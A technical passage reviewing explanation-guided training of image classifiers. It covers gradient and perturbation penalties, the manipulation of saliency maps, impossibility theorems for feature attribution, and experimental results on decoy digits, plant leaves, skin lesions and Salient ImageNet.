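Every training scan has $x = 0$ or $x = 1$. The slope of $g$ is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero, even though $g$ rises from 0 to 1 between them. A classifier with the score $10\,(g(x) - 0.5)$ would put the probability of "sick" at 0.7% without the token and 99.3% with it. If the token predicts the label perfectly in the training data, the log-loss is only 0.007. Gradient maps would show no influence of the token on these scans, or on new scans in which it is absent or fully visible. Occlusion would reveal the influence, because covering the token lowers $g$ from 1 to 0.

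### Smoothness and gradient penalties

This model is locally insensitive to the token at every training scan but globally sensitive to it. The possible size of this discrepancy depends on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most $M$ per unit of $x$, a function with zero slope at 0 and 1 can reach a slope of at most $M/2$ halfway and rise by at most $M/4$ in total. For a linear function, $M$ is zero, so a zero slope at one point means a zero slope everywhere. If the slope were zero at training points spaced $h$ apart from 0 to 1, the total rise would be at most $Mh/4$. For $g$, $M$ is 6, so points 0.1 apart would limit the rise to 0.15. A developer can therefore limit the discrepancy by making the function smoother or by training on more values of the irrelevant feature.

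Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, analysed both options. Their first theorem concerns gradient penalties in a regression task with two features, the second of which is irrelevant. The model is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown function as random and assumes that its values at nearby inputs are similar. The correlation between the values at inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$ is

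$$k(x, \tilde x) = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{2} \frac{(x_i - \tilde x_i)^2}{2\theta_i^2}\right).$$

The length scale $\theta_i$ determines how far one has to move along feature $i$ before the function changes much. With a length scale of 1, the values at two points one unit apart have a correlation of 0.61. With a length scale of 10, it is 0.995. Heo and colleagues average over the length scales, using the same Gamma distribution for both values of $\theta_i^{-2}$, with mean $\alpha/\beta$. They also require the derivative with respect to the second feature to be exactly zero at every training example. Under these assumptions,

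$$f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\geq\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ gives the order of growth and omits constants. To keep the right-hand side small, $\alpha/\beta$ must be small, which means long length scales and very smooth functions. The function then also becomes smooth along the feature that the model should use. Separate distributions for the two features would avoid this, but Heo and colleagues point out that developers of deep networks can usually only smooth the whole model, for example by penalising large weights.

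The theorem is weaker evidence that a failure must occur than that the possible change in output grows as functions become less smooth. The omitted constants depend on the data and can be negative, and a negative lower bound does not force the output to change. The proof also uses an approximation for small $\delta$.

Heo and colleagues derive a similar result for a two-layer ReLU network. If the output's gradients with respect to the marked features are exactly zero at the training examples, moving those features by $\Delta x$ can change the output by an amount of order $(\lVert v \rVert^2 + \lVert W \rVert^2)\,\lVert \Delta x \rVert$, where $W$ and $v$ are the weights of the two layers. Smaller weights reduce the possible change, but they also limit how strongly the network can respond to the relevant features.

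Ordinary training can find solutions like $g$, even when nobody has designed the network to evade the explanation penalty. Heo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on a toy dataset of points in a plane, penalising the derivative with respect to the vertical coordinate. The boundary between the classes should have been a vertical line. Without a penalty on large weights, it was vertical near the training points but curved between them. A strong weight penalty straightened it.

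### Training on perturbed inputs

The second option is to vary the irrelevant features during training and require the right answer each time. If the mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 elsewhere, Heo and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(x^{(n)}), y^{(n)}\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \leq \kappa} \ell\big(f(x^{(n)} + \epsilon \odot m^{(n)}), y^{(n)}\big) \Big\},$$

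where $\ell$ is the usual loss and $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed in any one feature. The second term is the loss under the most harmful change.

The range $\kappa$ has to be large enough for training to discourage the shortcut. Suppose the classifier based on $g$ is given a healthy patient's scan without the token. If $\kappa$ is 1, the most harmful change adds the whole token, and the loss rises from 0.007 to 5.0. If $\kappa$ is 0.2, the loss rises only to 0.02, so training barely penalizes the shortcut.

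Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues use three approximations:

- Avg-Ex replaces the maximum with the average loss over several random perturbations, drawn from a normal distribution.
- PGD-Ex searches for a harmful perturbation by projected gradient descent. It repeatedly shifts the marked features in the direction that raises the loss and pulls them back if they leave the allowed range. The search took seven steps in their experiments. It may miss the worst perturbation, so it gives no guarantee. With $g$, a search that started exactly at $x = 0$ would not move at all, because the slope there is zero.
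- IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation. It gives each marked feature the interval from $\kappa$ below its value to $\kappa$ above, and computes layer by layer an interval that must contain every possible result. The loss then combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others. If the correct class still wins, no change within the range can alter the classification.

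The intervals in IBP-Ex are often too wide. Suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and one unit computes $x$ while another computes $-x$. Their sum is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. Such errors accumulate over the layers, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers. On photographs of skin lesions, IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.3 times for the gradient penalty and 4.9 times for PGD-Ex.

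Their second theorem concerns training of this kind, again with the two-feature Gaussian process. They call an input covered if the model's loss there is below a small threshold. The coverage gap $C$ is the greatest distance, along the irrelevant feature, from any possible input to the nearest covered one. Then

$$|f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \;\leq\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{max} f_{max},$$

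where $\delta_{max}$ is the greatest distance along that feature between any input and the training data, and $f_{max}$ is the largest value of the function. If $\alpha/\beta$, $\delta_{max}$ and $f_{max}$ are all 1, a gap of 0.5 allows the output to change by 1, while a gap of 0.05 allows a change of only 0.1. Better coverage can therefore limit the use of the shortcut without a smoother model.

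However, the theorem takes the coverage gap as given and does not show that Avg-Ex or PGD-Ex makes it small. Nobody can measure the gap over all possible images. IBP-Ex comes closer to a guarantee because it can certify the whole allowed range around a particular scan. The certificate applies only to that scan, so someone would have to compute the intervals again for a new patient's scan.

### Shortcuts spread over many features

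Random perturbations work less well when many features carry the shortcut. Heo and colleagues consider a linear regression in which $D$ irrelevant features all equal the target $y$, and one relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Avg-Ex adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best linear prediction weights each feature by the inverse of its noise variance, which is 1 for each irrelevant feature and $K$ for the relevant one. After dividing by the total, the weights are

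$$w_{irrelevant} = \frac{1}{K + D} \;\text{ each}, \qquad w_{relevant} = \frac{K}{K + D}.$$

With $K = 10$, the weights are:

| Irrelevant features, $D$ | Weight of the relevant feature | Total weight of the irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model can recover the shortcut because independent noise averages out. The mean of 90 noisy copies of $y$ has a variance of 1/90, compared with 1/10 for the relevant feature. A background of thousands of pixels provides far more copies.

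Heo and colleagues take this as a reason to combine perturbations with a gradient penalty, which covers all the marked features at once and needs no search. The linear example does not fully support this conclusion. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x + \epsilon \odot m))^2\big] = (y - f(x))^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d^2,$$

and $w_d$ is the input gradient of feature $d$. Random noise and a gradient penalty are therefore the same thing in a linear model, and a penalty of equal strength would also leave the relevant feature with a weight of 0.10. The penalty does have a practical advantage. Raising either $\sigma^2$ or the penalty's strength from 1 to 100 would restore the relevant weight to 0.92, but only the noise would badly distort the images.

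In a linear model, the exact worst-case perturbation avoids this problem because it moves every irrelevant feature in the harmful direction. It therefore changes the output by $\kappa$ times their total absolute weight, however many there are. In a deep network, that perturbation is hard to find because there are so many pixels.

The better argument for combining the two methods is that they fail differently in nonlinear networks. A gradient penalty can miss changes away from the training examples, while a search over perturbations can miss harmful directions. Heo and colleagues found signs of this on images with a digit in one half and an irrelevant but predictive pattern in the other. With the gradient penalty, the median size of the gradient over the irrelevant half was only 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient over the digit, so the penalty had suppressed the response to both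 halves. With IBP-Ex, the gradient over the irrelevant half was only 5% of the gradient over the digit, but its median size was 6.7. Both measures were low for the combined method.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, build the two ideas into one term. Their method, R4, penalises the largest masked gradient in a neighbourhood of each training example:

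$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert \leq \epsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\rVert_2 .$$

For $g$, neighbourhoods of radius 0.5 around 0 and 1 would include the midpoint, where the slope is 1.5. If the masked gradient stays below $\delta^*$ throughout the neighbourhood, changing the marked features by up to $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most $\delta^*\epsilon$. The guarantee again applies only to the neighbourhoods covered in training.

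The maximum is as hard to compute as before, so R4 also has three versions. Random sampling and gradient search underestimate the maximum, while interval bounds overestimate it. Ghitu and colleagues argue that adding a gradient penalty to IBP-Ex, as Heo and colleagues do, does not control the effects of curvature. This objection seems too strong, since the intervals in IBP-Ex contain every output in the allowed range, whatever the curvature. R4 has a clearer advantage over the ordinary gradient penalty, which applies at a single point.

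### Changing a map without changing the predictions

An explanation loss can also fall because the map has become wrong. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers with the usual loss plus a penalty on the classifiers' saliency maps. One version penalised attribution to the pixels that had scored highest in the original map. A developer who marked a highlighted region as irrelevant and retrained the network would use much the same loss.

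With Grad-CAM, the manipulation succeeded on at least 96% of 10,000 test images for each network, by the researchers' own threshold. The accuracy of the networks' top answers fell by only 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. Heo, Joo and Moon then altered pixels in order of importance and measured how much the predictions suffered. They found that the network they tested still relied on much the same pixels. Altering those ranked high in the original map hurt its predictions almost as much as it had before the manipulation, while altering those ranked high in the new map hurt them less than altering random pixels.

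Nothing in ordinary training favours such a network, but explanation-guided learning uses the same penalty that produced this one. In this experiment, unlike in a typical repair, the penalised pixels were the network's best evidence for the right answer, so it could not easily stay accurate without them. When the data also contain a good intended feature, learning to use it may be easier than hiding the shortcut. The experiment therefore does not show that explanation penalties usually fail.

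Checking the result with a second saliency method can help, but it is not reliable. In another version, the penalty made Grad-CAM highlight the edge of the picture on 82% to 97% of images, depending on the network, while layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the edge on fewer than 6%. But when the researchers targeted relevance propagation instead, 42% of one network's Grad-CAM maps changed as well. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Producing a convincing false map lowered top-five accuracy, the share of images with the correct class among the network's five best answers, by about 10 percentage points.

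Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why a map can be changed so freely. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so they lie on a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Training determines the classifier's output along this surface but not the output's slope in directions that leave it. For any classifier with bounded derivatives and any target map, there is therefore another classifier with identical outputs on all the data and a gradient map close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between the two maps is at most $d/D$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the surface and $D$ is the number of dimensions of the whole space.

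In their credit example, a bank's model gives a weight of 0.9 to gender and 0.1 to income. The bank then adds tax paid as an input. Tax is always 40% of income, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights for gender, income and tax become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, so gender now looks almost irrelevant in the gradient.

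The theorem proves that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training will find it. According to Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, ordinary training leaves the undetermined slopes essentially random, which makes maps noisy rather than deliberately misleading. To produce false maps, they had to train networks towards a chosen target, the shape of the number 42. The resulting maps closely matched it, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. An explanation penalty similarly gives training a target for the map. However, two models that agree on all the old data may still differ at another hospital if scans there lie off the surface, so changing the undetermined slopes could help or do harm there.

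The proposed remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface. In the credit example, the manipulated model then has the same map as the unmanipulated one. Estimating the surface for small colour photographs took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The remedy might fail for a token that is always either absent or fully visible. No real scans show the token partly visible, so a strict projection could remove its direction from the map.

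It is also possible to manipulate the input and leave the model alone. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made barely visible changes to photographs so that, for example, the map for a dog looked like the map for a cat. The classification stayed the same in every case, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001. They trace the effect to curvature. Let $h$ be the gradient scaled to length one, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby images with the same output. For a smoothed version of the network whose gradient does not vanish,

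$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \leq |\lambda_{max}|\; d(p, p_0),$$

where $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the images along which the output stays constant, and $\lambda_{max}$ is the greatest curvature of the surface formed by images with that output. Smoothing the ReLU functions lowers the limit on the curvature, and computing maps from a smoothed copy of the network made them harder to manipulate.

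An optimiser took a few thousand steps to find each of these altered photographs, so natural images are unlikely to have the same effect by accident. The attack matters mainly when someone else supplies the image. For explanation-guided learning, the curvature is the greater concern, because the gradient at a training example may be very different from the gradient at nearby points.

### Impossibility results for attribution methods

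Replacing the gradient with a more elaborate attribution method does not remove these limits. Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete, meaning that their attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baseline inputs. They are also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these two properties make a method unreliable for questions about how a model behaves near the input.

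One feature is enough to see why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. The line $f(x) = x$ gets an attribution of 1. So does a function that rises to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and is falling through 1 at $x = 1$. Increasing the feature slightly raises the first output and lowers the second, but the attributions are identical. In general, one can fix a model's behaviour near the input and then adjust it elsewhere to obtain any attribution. For a test based only on the attribution, it follows that

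$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

For a test of whether a model's output depends on a feature, sensitivity is the worst-case probability of correctly identifying a model whose output does, and specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly identifying one whose output does not. The test can do no better than tossing a coin, which achieves 0.5 for both.

The theorem assumes that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, including those that moderately large ReLU networks can compute. It also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of values in question. This second assumption can fail for shortcuts. If we ask what happens when the token disappears, and use the same scan without the token as the baseline, the theorem does not apply. The integrated gradients over the token's pixels then add up to exactly the change in the output, but comparing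 the outputs for the two scans gives the same number without a map.

A worst-case theorem might not describe the networks that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if a small increase in a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. Each image feature was a single pixel, and attributions for a larger region, such as a token, might be more informative.

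For small enough changes to a feature, the plain gradient is guaranteed to identify correctly whether the output is sensitive to that feature. This guarantee does not extend to removing a whole token, as $g$ shows.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another impossibility result, for features that carry nearly the same information, as a shortcut and the intended feature often do in training data. One accurate model may rely more on the first feature and another more on the second. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model must then differ between them, so it cannot also be stable unless it leaves the pair unranked. The proof is computer-checked and assumes only that such models exist. If a saliency map changes after a developer retrains a network with an explanation penalty, the penalty may not be the cause, so the developer should also compare maps from several training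 runs without the penalty.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: state the question precisely and run the model on changed inputs. They assume that the output changes at most $L$ times as fast as the feature. To find out whether changes of up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, one tries $n$ random values. This never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

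$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five values give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels, a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. Pasting a known token into other scans avoids this search.

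## Experiments on data with a known shortcut

The proofs limit what an explanation penalty can guarantee, but they don't show how often it fails in practice. To find out, researchers take training data with a known shortcut, mask the shortcut, and test the network on images where it no longer predicts the label. The penalties work very well when the shortcut is a small patch. They are less reliable when it fills much of the image, and they do little when it shares pixels with the object the network should recognise.

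### Small decoys

Ross and colleagues built the Decoy MNIST dataset by adding a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In the training images, the shade of the square is $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so the shade alone identifies the digit. In the test images, the shade is random. A small network with ordinary training classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. The same kind of network reached 96% on digits without squares. When a mask marked the squares and training penalized the input gradients there, accuracy on the test images rose to the same level.

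Ross and colleagues built the Iris-Cancer dataset by joining four measurements of a flower to 30 measurements of a breast tumour, with one species of flower for each diagnosis. When they removed the flower measurements from the test data, an ordinary network's average accuracy fell from 92% to 81%. A network penalised for relying on those measurements did almost equally well with and without them.

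The toy colour dataset tests whether masks can decide which of two equally good rules a network learns. In one class of 5-by-5-pixel images, the four corners have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule. Masking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, made the network use the top row instead. As few as 50 annotated images were enough if every training batch included them. If batches of 256 were drawn at random, about half would contain none of the 50. For a wide range of settings between these extremes, the network mixed the two rules.

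On Decoy MNIST, "find another explanation" recovered the ordinary accuracy after one round, without anyone marking the squares, but by the last round some of the networks were using the squares again. On Iris-Cancer, the later networks were less accurate in training but more accurate on the test data, so choosing among them by training accuracy would have meant picking the wrong one.

Other researchers confirmed the result on decoy digits. Rieger and colleagues measured 60.1% for ordinary training, 99.0% for the gradient penalty and 97.2% for CDEP, which penalises a feature group's contribution instead of its gradient. Friedrich and colleagues tested six methods on digits and on a harder version with small pictures of clothing. Their test accuracies, in per cent, were:

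| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on data without decoys | 98.8 | 89.1 |
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 58.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Influence-function penalty (RBR) | 99.1 | 87.6 |
| Altered copies of the images | 98.9 | 87.7 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 |
| Grad-CAM reward (their version of HINT) | 96.6 | 58.2 |

On the digits, every method nearly closed the gap. On the clothing, the Grad-CAM penalty and CDEP closed about two thirds of it, but rewarding the network for highlighting the relevant region closed none of it. That last result supports the objection that a network can use the relevant region and the shortcut at the same time.

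Friedrich and colleagues also tried turning the methods on after 50 passes of ordinary training, when the network already relied on the decoy. This is closer to what a developer faces after finding a fault in a finished model. All the methods except CDEP and RBR restored accuracy.

### Larger decoys, plant leaves and photographs

Heo and colleagues made the digit test harder by giving the shortcut half of the image. The other half contains the digit, and the two halves swap places at random. In the test images, the shortcut always goes with a wrong digit, so a network that followed it alone would get every image wrong. They also used three sets of photographs:

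- Leaves of healthy and diseased plants, with the background masked. In the test images, the average colour of the training images replaces the background.
- Skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), with masks over the coloured patches found only beside harmless lesions.
- Salient ImageNet, from which they took about 600 photographs in six classes. Its masks mark regions that people have judged irrelevant to the class.

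The comparison includes the three kinds of perturbation training. Avg-Ex changes the masked pixels at random, PGD-Ex searches for harmful changes to them, and IBP-Ex uses intervals that contain every allowed change. Worst-group accuracy is a network's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The groups are the ten digits for the digit images and the two kinds of leaf for the leaf images. For the skin lesions, they are cancers, harmless lesions with a patch, and harmless lesions without one.

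On Salient ImageNet, Heo and colleagues instead measured relative core sensitivity (RCS). If $a_C$ is the accuracy with noise added to the irrelevant region, $a_S$ the accuracy with noise added to the relevant region, and $\bar a$ their average,

$$RCS = 100 \times \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}.$$

A network with $a_C = 90\%$ and $a_S = 70\%$ scores 50, and the best possible score is 100. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy or RCS:

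| Training | Decoy digits | Skin lesions | Plant leaves | Salient ImageNet (RCS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 / 10.5 | 77.3 / 55.9 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 96.4 / 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 88.3 / 52.5 |
| CDEP | 14.5 / 10.0 | 73.4 / 60.9 | 67.9 / 54.2 | – |
| Avg-Ex | 29.5 / 19.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 | 76.3 / 64.5 | – |
| PGD-Ex | 67.6 / 51.4 | 78.7 / 64.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 93.8 / 58.7 |
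| IBP-Ex | 68.1 / 47.6 | 75.1 / 64.2 | 76.6 / 73.8 | – |
| PGD-Ex + gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.6 / 67.5 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 94.6 / 65.0 |
| IBP-Ex + gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.0 | 78.4 / 65.2 | 81.7 / 80.1 | – |

The gradient penalty, which had solved the small-square version completely, reached only 72.5% accuracy on the harder version. Both combinations solved the harder version almost completely, which fits the theoretical argument that gradient penalties and perturbations fail in different ways. Heo and colleagues chose each method's settings on validation images that had the same misleading shortcuts as the test images, so a developer without such images might do worse. Their results for the gradient penalty are also inconsistent, since its best average accuracy was 64.1% in a separate test of different penalty weights, though both figures are far below those of the combinations.

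The penalty still performed poorly with other explanation methods. With integrated gradients in place of the plain gradient, average accuracy on the harder digits was 26.7%. In a small image transformer, supervising attention maps raised average accuracy from 10.0% to 19.0%, but worst-group accuracy was only 8.1%, while PGD-Ex reached 64.6% average and 37.4% worst-group accuracy.

The plant results show the difference between local and global insensitivity. Heo and colleagues also tested networks on leaves with random noise added to the background. With weak noise, worst-group accuracy was 66.1% for the gradient penalty and 67.2% for its combination with PGD-Ex. With the strongest noise, the figures were 34.8% and 50.8%. The penalty alone nearly matched the combination only when the backgrounds were close to those in training.

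On Salient ImageNet, the gradient penalty slightly improved the RCS but reduced accuracy by eight points, probably because it also suppressed useful features. Combining the penalty with PGD-Ex reduced accuracy by less than two points. When noise covered the irrelevant regions, the combined method's accuracy hardly changed (93.8%), while the ordinary network's fell to 87.5%.

The improvement on skin lesions was the least convincing. Ordinary training recognised 55.9% of the harmless lesions without a patch and 79.6% of the cancers. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on those harmless lesions to 67.1% but lowered it on cancers to 63.2%, so the share of cancers missed rose from 20% to 37%. A hospital could reasonably prefer the ordinarily trained network, despite its lower worst-group accuracy. PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty was better balanced, recognising 69.6% of the harmless lesions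 without a patch and 70.4% of the cancers. With three runs per method, many of the differences are uncertain. The average accuracies in the table are also lower than the mean of the reported group accuracies, by four points for CDEP and three for IBP-Ex.

Heo and colleagues then painted over the patches in photographs of harmless lesions. Accuracy on these photographs fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD-Ex, from 98.5% to 81.6% for IBP-Ex, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for IBP-Ex with the gradient penalty. The networks therefore still seemed to use the patches, although the results varied widely between runs. Heo and colleagues suggest that lesions with patches are easier to classify for other reasons. This explains little of the PGD-Ex result, because accuracy with the patches painted over was about the same as on harmless lesions that never had one (65.4%).

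Ghitu and colleagues repeated much of this comparison with R4, which penalises the largest masked gradient in a neighbourhood of each training image. On the plant leaves, worst-group accuracy was 52.5% for ordinary training, 64.8% for the gradient penalty, 76.0% for its combination with IBP-Ex and 82.3% for the interval version of R4. On the skin lesions, the same four methods reached 51.7%, 63.0%, 70.9% and 71.5%, and the random-sampling version of R4 reached 78.2%. But the random-sampling version was unreliable on the plants, where its worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with a standard deviation of 29 points. On Salient ImageNet, the gradient-search version raised the RCS from 48.5 to 68.5 without reducing accuracy. No single version of R4 was best on every dataset.

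### Conflicting results for CDEP on skin lesions

In Heo and colleagues' comparison, CDEP did no better than ordinary training on the digits or the plants and only slightly better on the worst group of skin lesions. Rieger and colleagues had reported that it was the best method on the skin lesions. They measured AUC and also F1, a score that combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that are correct:

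| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without the patched images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary, all images | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Heo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in the networks and the measures. Rieger and colleagues retrained only the last layers of a large network pretrained on ImageNet, while Heo and colleagues trained a much smaller one from scratch. A pretrained network already has features for shapes and textures, so it may be easier to train it to use something other than the patch.

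The choice of measure matters because AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it can fail to reveal a shortcut. Suppose a network lowers its cancer score whenever it sees a patch. This doesn't change the ranking of lesions without patches, so the AUC on those lesions stays the same. But if the threshold between "cancer" and "harmless" suits a training set full of patches, many harmless lesions without one will be classified as cancer. This could be why the AUC was only 0.01 lower after ordinary training than after training without the patched images, even though ordinary training did badly on harmless lesions without patches in the other comparison. The small difference also means that CDEP had little to correct by Rieger and colleagues' main measure. Leaving out the patched images did almost as well as CDEP.

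The results of the two comparisons differ more for the gradient penalty than for CDEP. In Heo and colleagues' table, the two methods have almost the same worst-group accuracy on skin lesions (60.2% and 60.9%). In Rieger and colleagues' table, the gradient penalty is far worse than no penalty at all. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train it with small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not try many settings. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on image transformers, also describes the gradient penalty as sensitive to its settings, which had to be tuned separately for each model. Rieger and colleagues' low score from 2019 is therefore weak evidence against the gradient penalty.

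CDEP also helped on film reviews with planted words. When one word marked every positive review and another marked every negative one, CDEP raised test accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4%. When the planted words were "the" and "a", it raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.2%.

Friedrich and colleagues found that on skin lesions the maps could improve without any gain in accuracy. A Grad-CAM penalty lowered their measure of how strongly Grad-CAM maps highlight the patches from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. For LIME maps, which the training had not supervised, the measure fell only from 63.6% to 34.7%. Friedrich and colleagues take the better maps as proof that the methods are useful. However, the patches were already in the photographs, so there was no version of the data without them for comparison, and overall accuracy may not show whether the network stopped using them. After training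 with the input-gradient penalty, some maps highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, another possible shortcut.

### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) varied the kind of shortcut and kept everything else the same. They pasted grey pictures of clothing, at random sizes and angles, onto small colour photographs, and trained networks to name the item of clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper left corner, the kind of background (such as ships or frogs), or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In one set of test images, it matched 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

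Dembinsky and colleagues used the masks, which outlined the clothing, to apply four objectives that Ying and colleagues had proposed for answering questions about photographs. Sufficiency alters the image to leave only the item on a uniform background, and uncertainty covers the item with a disc. Invariance and alignment constrain the gradient map. They tested each objective separately and all four together, on a convolutional network trained from scratch and an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tried five weights for each objective and trained five networks with each.

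The experiments measured four things: the network's accuracy when the shortcut is random, how much it relies on the item compared with the shortcut, how much the saliency map overlaps the item, and how faithful the map is to the network. Most earlier studies had measured only one or two of these, which made it hard to tell whether a better map came with a better network.

Altering the images improved accuracy with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while constraining the map improved it by at most 1.6. Sufficiency was the most effective objective, especially for squares and for backgrounds that matched the label in 95% of training images. The uncertainty objective rarely helped. No objective made much difference where the shortcut was weak or absent, because ordinary training left little to correct. The pattern was similar for the transformer, which started out more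 accurate and had less room for improvement.

The gains often came with lower accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked, as one would expect if the model relied on it less. The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when all four were used together, and the combination often reduced accuracy on such images more than a single objective did. Dembinsky and colleagues reused the weights they had chosen for each objective separately, so tuning the weights together might have given a better result.

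Even these modest gains are probably overstated. In the main results, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the weight for each objective that gave the best accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts, then reported the gain on those same images. (Their appendix instead describes tuning on a validation set.) If an objective had no effect and the results for the five weights varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of them would still look 1.2 points better on average. That is not far below the largest gain from constraining the map. A developer whose images all contain the shortcut could not choose the weight this way.

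### Why masks fail against a colour cast

A mask of the clothing separates it from a square in the corner and from most of the background, but it can't separate the clothing from its colour. If the item has brightness $o_i$ at pixel $i$ and the cast adds a colour $t$ to the whole image, the network receives

$$x_i = o_i + t.$$

Cutting out the item removes the surrounding pixels, but every remaining pixel still contains $t$. The clothing is grey, so any tint in it comes from the cast, and in principle one pixel is enough to identify the cast. Sufficiency then trains the network to name the item from an image whose colour still indicates what the item is.

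Constraining the saliency map fails for a similar reason. If the network reads the colour from the clothing, its attributions lie inside the mask, so neither invariance nor alignment penalises this. These objectives might still discourage the network from reading the colour in the background, and so weaken the shortcut a little. In the experiments, they were more competitive with sufficiency on colour casts than on the other shortcuts, but their gains were small and inconsistent.

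Rieger and colleagues had met the same problem with digits coloured differently for each class. When they reversed the colours in the test images, accuracy was 0.2% with both ordinary training and the gradient penalty. Expected gradients reached 10%, but only because the network gave the same answer for every image. CDEP, with its penalty on single pixels, reached 31%. This is still poor, since Rieger and colleagues point out that converting the images to greyscale would solve the problem. Randomly changing the colours during training might similarly help against a colour cast, but someone would first have to know that colour is the shortcut.

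### Changes in the network and changes in the map

To find out which evidence the networks used, Dembinsky and colleagues showed them images with only the clothing or only the shortcut. If $A_{item}$ and $A_{shortcut}$ are the accuracies on these images, the preference for the item is

$$\Phi = A_{item} - A_{shortcut}.$$

After ordinary training, the convolutional network relied mainly on the square even when the square matched the label only half the time. It relied mainly on the background or colour cast only when these matched the label much more often. When the shortcut was a square or a strongly predictive background, Sufficiency shifted the network towards the clothing most reliably. Uncertainty sometimes reduced accuracy on the shortcut alone, but often reduced accuracy on the clothing as well.

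This measure somewhat favours sufficiency. The clothing-only images have the same uniform background as the images sufficiency trains the network on, so part of the improvement may come from practice with such images. The accuracy gain with random shortcuts is better evidence because those test images have ordinary backgrounds.

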